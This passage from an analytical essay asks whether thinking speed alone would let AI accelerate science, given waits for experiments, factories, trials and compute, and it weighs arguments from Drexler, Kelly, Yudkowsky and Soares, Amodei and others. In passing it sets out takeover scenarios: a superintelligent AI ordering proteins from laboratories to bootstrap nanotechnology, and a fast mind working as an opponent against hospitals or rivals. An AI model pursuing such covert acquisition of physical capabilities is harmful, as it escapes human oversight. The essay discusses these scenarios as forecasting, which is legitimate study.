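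The history of the Riemann hypothesis gives some reason to doubt that speed alone would have been enough. Human mathematicians have put a great deal of effort into it without finding a proof. If the equivalent of a hundred mathematicians had worked on it full time for a century, they would have put in 10,000 years of thought, which one mind at k = 1,000,000 would get through in less than four days. A sped-up human might have needed far longer than that, or might never have found a proof. But those 10,000 years would have been split among people who each had to learn the subject afresh, and much of what they knew would have been lost when they died, so they are a poor guide to what one mind could do if it never had to stop.

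The form of the proof suggests one way that abundant thinking time changes the work. Alpöge's first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A version five days later had 76,000 lines, about 220 times fewer. At 100 lines a day, a person would need nearly 700 working years to write the first version, so they would have had to look for a neater argument before starting. A machine can write the long version, check that it is correct, and shorten it afterwards.

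## How long experiments and construction keep a fast mind waiting

A program that proves theorems can check its work on the computer it runs on, but one that designs engines has to wait until somebody builds an engine and starts it. Drexler, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all knew about this delay before 2000, and they dealt with it by adding the premise that fast minds would have tools that build things atom by atom, almost as quickly as the minds could design them.

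### Molecular manufacturing as an extra premise

Drexler conceded in 1986 that experiments would slow down AI engineers, "but not so much as one might expect". He argued that engineers have to test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. For example, nobody can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after being forged and bent ten million times, because that depends on tiny cracks. Machines that put every atom in its designed place, which he called assemblers, would remove most of this unpredictability, so designers could calculate what they now have to test. The remaining experiments would go quickly because assemblers would build apparatus the size of a living cell in minutes, make a million motions per second and run a million ordinary experiments at once.

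Such tools would suit a mind at k = 1,000,000 well, because each motion would take one subjective second, about as long as a person needs to pick up a screw. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a system that could build a copy of itself. At a million atoms per second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 32 subjective years. But each copy would make more copies, so there would be 68 billion after ten hours, and within a day they would together weigh a ton if the chemicals lasted.

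Large objects would still take a long time to build. Drexler imagined a sheet of assembler arms that adds a hundred layers of atoms per second. It would take about an hour to build something as thick as a sheet of paper and over a year to build a slab a metre thick. Faster arms would give off more heat, perhaps enough to destroy the machinery.

Drexler also expected engineers to spend the years before the first assembler designing things for it to build. At k = 1,000, a fast mind could do 5,000 years of this design work during a wait of five calendar years. He thought designs with enough margin for error would often work the first time.

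Yudkowsky, who accepted Drexler's claims about such "fast infrastructures", guessed in September 1998 that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after somebody built an AI with more than human scientific ability. The one-hour figure makes sense only if the AI has very fast tools almost from the start, since even an ordinary parcel delivery usually takes longer than that.

Bostrom expected superintelligence without molecular manufacturing to change a great deal, but not the whole physical landscape. With molecular manufacturing but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the day, though people would probably need several years to solve the design problems and make most things that way. He thought either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. The speed argument requires fast minds to develop fast tools, and they would have to do so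 at the pace of ordinary equipment.

### What people can build atom by atom

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, is doing the work that comes closest to an assembler. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on the theory for more than two decades, coauthored the company's main papers, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the research.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method. The researchers scatter tall molecules on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its top. They cool everything to four degrees above absolute zero and bring a flat silicon chip towards one of the molecules, a twentieth of a nanometre closer on each try, until the carbon pair bonds to the chip. Then they pull the chip back with the pair attached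 and move it over a fresh molecule to add the next pair. Their largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also extended pairs already on the chip into four-atom chains. Each kind of step worked between 84% and 97% of the time.

The same company can also remove atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that one of their molecular tools removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, and that they removed about ten atoms in sequence. An earlier tool was much less predictable. On bare silicon, it left carbon behind about 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Replacing a single atom in the tool's structure and shortening its legs fixed the problem.

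These experiments show that people can build by placing atoms mechanically, which many chemists had doubted, but they are still very far from Drexler's numbers. If each step works 97% of the time, the chance of a thousand steps without a mistake is less than one in ten trillion. Even 163 successes out of 163 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. A mistake need not ruin the structure, since Blue and colleagues could pick up some stray atoms afterwards, but corrections take time too. At one minute per carbon pair, a single tool would need about 950 years to place the billion atoms of Drexler's self-copying system.

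Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be able to develop nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, they call the engineering mostly "a cognitive challenge" and doubt that the testing would have to take long. They suggest starting with ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells that build proteins from genetic instructions. An AI could use proteins to build better tools, then use those tools to build machines out of stronger materials. Algae show that a microscopic solar-powered factory can copy itself in less than a day.

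This is a better argument than pointing to assemblers, because ribosomes exist and laboratories already sell proteins made to order. But cells take time to grow. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, which is nearly five subjective months at k = 10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their case for human defeat doesn't depend on this technology, and they left it out of the takeover story in their book. Without this technology, a fast mind has to work with the same laboratories and factories as everyone else.

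### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, criticized the idea of instant progress in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He quoted a scenario in which a new AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better ones. Kelly imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appeared on 12 February 2045 and said "not much" would happen the next day.

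Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that enough intelligent thought can solve a problem on its own. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature, he argued, because the necessary data aren't in it. Collecting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations don't remove the delay either, because someone has to check them against real cells, which still function at their normal speed.

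Kelly wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and the history of physics gives his claim good support. Theorists had by then spent decades working out supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle, but the Large Hadron Collider has found no sign of those partners. A million more years of thought without experiments might only have produced more theories about particles that don't exist.

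Kelly's conclusion that "you can relax" is weaker. His argument rules out discoveries in the first hour or day, but he also hoped that AI would significantly accelerate discovery, and he set no limit on how much. If fast minds made a century of progress in ten years, all of his examples could still be correct.

In his late-2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a fast mind would respond to the delay by first aiming to build faster physical tools. The humans in his story about the slow aliens follow the same plan when they wait for their parcel. For a mind at k = 1,000,000, a two-day delivery takes about 5,500 subjective years. The wait is worthwhile if the tools work, but if the first batch fails, the mind has to wait another 5,500 years.

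### Fewer rounds, and shorter ones

When researchers need the results of one round of experiments to plan the next, the time a project spends on experiments is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. Fifty month-long rounds take a little over four years. Faster thinking doesn't directly reduce the number of rounds or their length, so the replies to Kelly are mostly about how better planning could.

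One reply is that people often had the evidence they needed for a discovery and failed to use it. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay written against Kelly, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon to carry people flew in 1783. Lenses existed for well over two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells. In these cases a thousand extra years of thought might have helped a lot. It's hard to know how many such discoveries remain, because people notice them only afterwards.

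Protein folding was one of the steps in the scenario that Kelly quoted. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, without new experiments on those proteins. But it could do this quickly because it had learned from the shapes of well over a hundred thousand proteins, which people had spent half a century measuring.

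Simulating a protein from the laws of physics is much slower than the protein's real motion. Anton 3, a supercomputer built for this job, simulates about 200 microseconds of a small protein's motion per day, which is some 400 million times slower than the protein moves. A mind that replaced experiments with exact simulation would usually wait longer. It would need shortcuts, and Kelly is right that somebody has to test whether those work.

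Yudkowsky and Soares take the delay more seriously than the people Kelly criticized did. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they admit that minds a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse. Replacing the horse with a car ten times faster makes the whole trip only two and a half times faster, because the shopping still takes an hour.

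They then list ways in which extra thinking can reduce the need for tests. A researcher can look for the answer in old data, find a quicker test, or run many unreliable tests side by side instead of a slow reliable one. She can also combine several tests into one and work out afterwards which result came from what. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one after another might take 1,024 rounds. Instead, she could number the chemicals in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, with every chemical going into the mixtures where its number has a 1. The pattern of mixtures that kill the bacterium spells out the number of the right chemical after a single round. (This works only if the chemicals don't interfere with one another, which real chemicals often do.)

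Sometimes a builder can skip a test by preparing for every likely result. Yudkowsky and Soares mention early GPS satellites, which could keep time with or without Einstein's correction for relativity. They also argue that careful thinkers knew his theory of gravity was right before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. They say the test took eight years, but Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. His first prediction of how much the sun bends starlight came eight years before the eclipse, in 1911, and was half the correct amount. He found that mistake by reasoning, without eclipse observations, so the real history supports their case better than their version does.

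Yudkowsky and Soares's other historical example, the Human Genome Project, took 13 years instead of the planned 15, so it went only about 1.15 times as fast as planned. But they also note that the researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and machines. If more than half the mapping took two years and the rest took eleven, the work sped up at least fivefold. A fast mind might have designed the better machines sooner, though people would still have had to build and install them.

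Running experiments in parallel reduces the number of rounds but doesn't shorten each one. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, and hypothetical warehouses full of such machines. With enough of them, a researcher could try a million drugs against a disease in a dish. But to learn whether a drug makes mice live longer, she has to wait two or three years for the mice to grow old, however many she has. Five rounds would take more than a decade.

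A result from early 2026 shows how well automated experiments can work on a suitable subject. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and had it look for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures designed by the model, and the cost of the protein fell by about 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. The reactions take only hours, and each round covered about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person with a pipette could manage. A faster model would have saved only the time spent choosing mixtures.

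Choosing problems with quick feedback, such as those in software and mathematics, doesn't help anyone who wants a cure for ageing or a new power station.

### Drugs, factories and training runs

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, found that in the 2010s, drugs that reached the market took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval. Trials took about 9.2 of those years and regulatory review took 1.3. John VerWey of Georgetown University calculated in 2021 that chip factories in the United States took an average of 736 days to get from the start of construction to production. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on some 16,000 chips. At roughly 400 trillion useful operations per chip per second, that takes about 67 days.

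| Wait | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | Subjective time at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, first trial to approval | 10.5 years | 10,500 years | 10.5 million years |
| US chip factory | 736 days | 2,000 years | 2 million years |
| Llama 3.1 training run | 67 days | 183 years | 183,000 years |
| Drexler's assembler copying itself | 1,000 seconds | 12 days | 32 years |

These times aren't all fixed by nature. VerWey found that chip factories in Japan took an average of 584 days to build, so at least a fifth of the American wait seems to come from rules, habits or a shortage of skilled builders. A fast mind that couldn't change those things would have to wait too.

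Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little thinking speed can matter once people know how to solve a problem. Scientists chose the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese researchers published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. If the design was the only thinking, then p, the share of the time spent thinking, is 2/342, and an infinitely fast mind would deliver the vaccine only two days earlier, speeding up the project by a factor of 1.006. This estimate leaves out the thinking needed to plan the trials, organise production and review the results. But even if all this took 100 of the 342 days, the project would be only 1.4 times as fast.

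Decades of earlier research had made the quick design possible, and a faster mind might have shortened that research a great deal. In the final trial, Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited about four months for 196 of them to fall ill with COVID-19. With more money and ten times as many volunteers, the cases would have come in much faster. But the two doses were four weeks apart, and the researchers counted cases only from two weeks after the second. The trial would therefore have taken at least six weeks with any number of volunteers, which is 115 subjective years at k = 1,000.

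### Amodei's limits and slow adoption

Dario Amodei listed five limits of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed. Data is scarce for some questions, as in particle physics. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable mind can't predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change impose constraints. The laws of physics set limits that nobody can get around. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time.

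Even with them, Amodei thought AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. By the project formula, a tenfold gain is possible only if external waiting takes up no more than a tenth of a project's original time. The biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues studied allowed only a 3.7-fold gain, so Amodei must expect fast minds to reorganise research as well as think faster.

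He gives a fairly good reason to expect this for clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes only a quarter as many patients. Better drugs would get through some trials sooner, but they would save less time where doctors have to watch for side effects that take five years to appear.

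In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products each happen at a different pace. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

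Experiments also limit how quickly a technology can be put to dangerous uses. Engineers learn how a self-driving car handles rare events by letting it drive, and thinking faster doesn't make those events happen more often. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2016 that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Ten thousand cars would need about six and a half weeks, but few governments would allow that many untested cars on their roads, so the makers have to start with fewer and build up trust.

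Like Max More's 1998 point about organisations, this is a strong argument about the economy as a whole, but it gives less reason to think anyone is safe from a fast opponent. Somebody who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital's consent. Rivals also face the same slow factories and trials. If two groups each need a chip plant that takes two years to build, the one with the fast mind can't finish construction sooner, but it may have a much better chip design by then.

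### When the experiments run on computers

AI research would still have to wait for computing power, even though its experiments are programs and so seem to avoid most of these delays. The experiments need a great deal of computing power, and faster researchers don't create more. If a company's chips are already busy day and night, a researcher who thinks of a thousand times as many experiments mostly makes the queue longer. The machine researchers may also need the same chips for their own thinking.

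Economists measure this problem by the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, extra thinking is useless without extra computing power. Above 1, thinking can replace computing power well enough for progress to rise without limit. If p is now the share of research that depends on thinking, the standard formula is

gain = ((1 − p) + p × k<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

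At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and this becomes the project formula. The table assumes that p is one half and that computing power stays the same while thinking increases a thousandfold.

| Elasticity σ | Gain at k = 1,000 | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

The last figure comes from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who in 2025 studied staff numbers and research computing at four leading AI companies. One of their two models gave σ = 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power. The other gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense, so the natural reading is that the true value is close to zero, and then a thousandfold increase in thinking would gain almost nothing.

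The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. In the first model, a company with ten times the computing power can do ten times as much experimental work. The second accounts for the growth of the newest AI models. If a company has ten times the computing power but its best model takes ten times as much computing power to train, it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. How much the extra computing power helps therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. They often can, but some methods that work well on small models stop helping on large ones, and researchers can only find out which by testing them on large models.

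Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that this bottleneck would probably not stop a rapid acceleration early on. Automated researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop the unpromising ones sooner. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power that later experiments need, so a discovery that halves it for a training run lets the same chips do twice as many runs of equal quality. These points are reasonable, but they leave open how far the savings could go, and they mostly depend on good judgement instead of speed.

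*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured that judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research. AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding program ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

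For a laboratory short of chips, this is like having 2.3 times as many. It is good evidence against the claim that a shortage of computing power must keep automated research at the human pace, especially since the model had to beat the best expert on each problem, not the average one. But the experts and the model both started from problems already chosen and defined for them. Models did much worse in Epoch AI's invention test, which required them to devise their own method.

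The gain in *TasteVal* also came from better choices, and running a model faster wouldn't improve its choices unless it used the extra time to choose more carefully. More careful choices could still help a lot when experiments are expensive. If a training run takes 67 days, a mind at k = 1,000 has 183 subjective years to study the results of the last run and plan the next.
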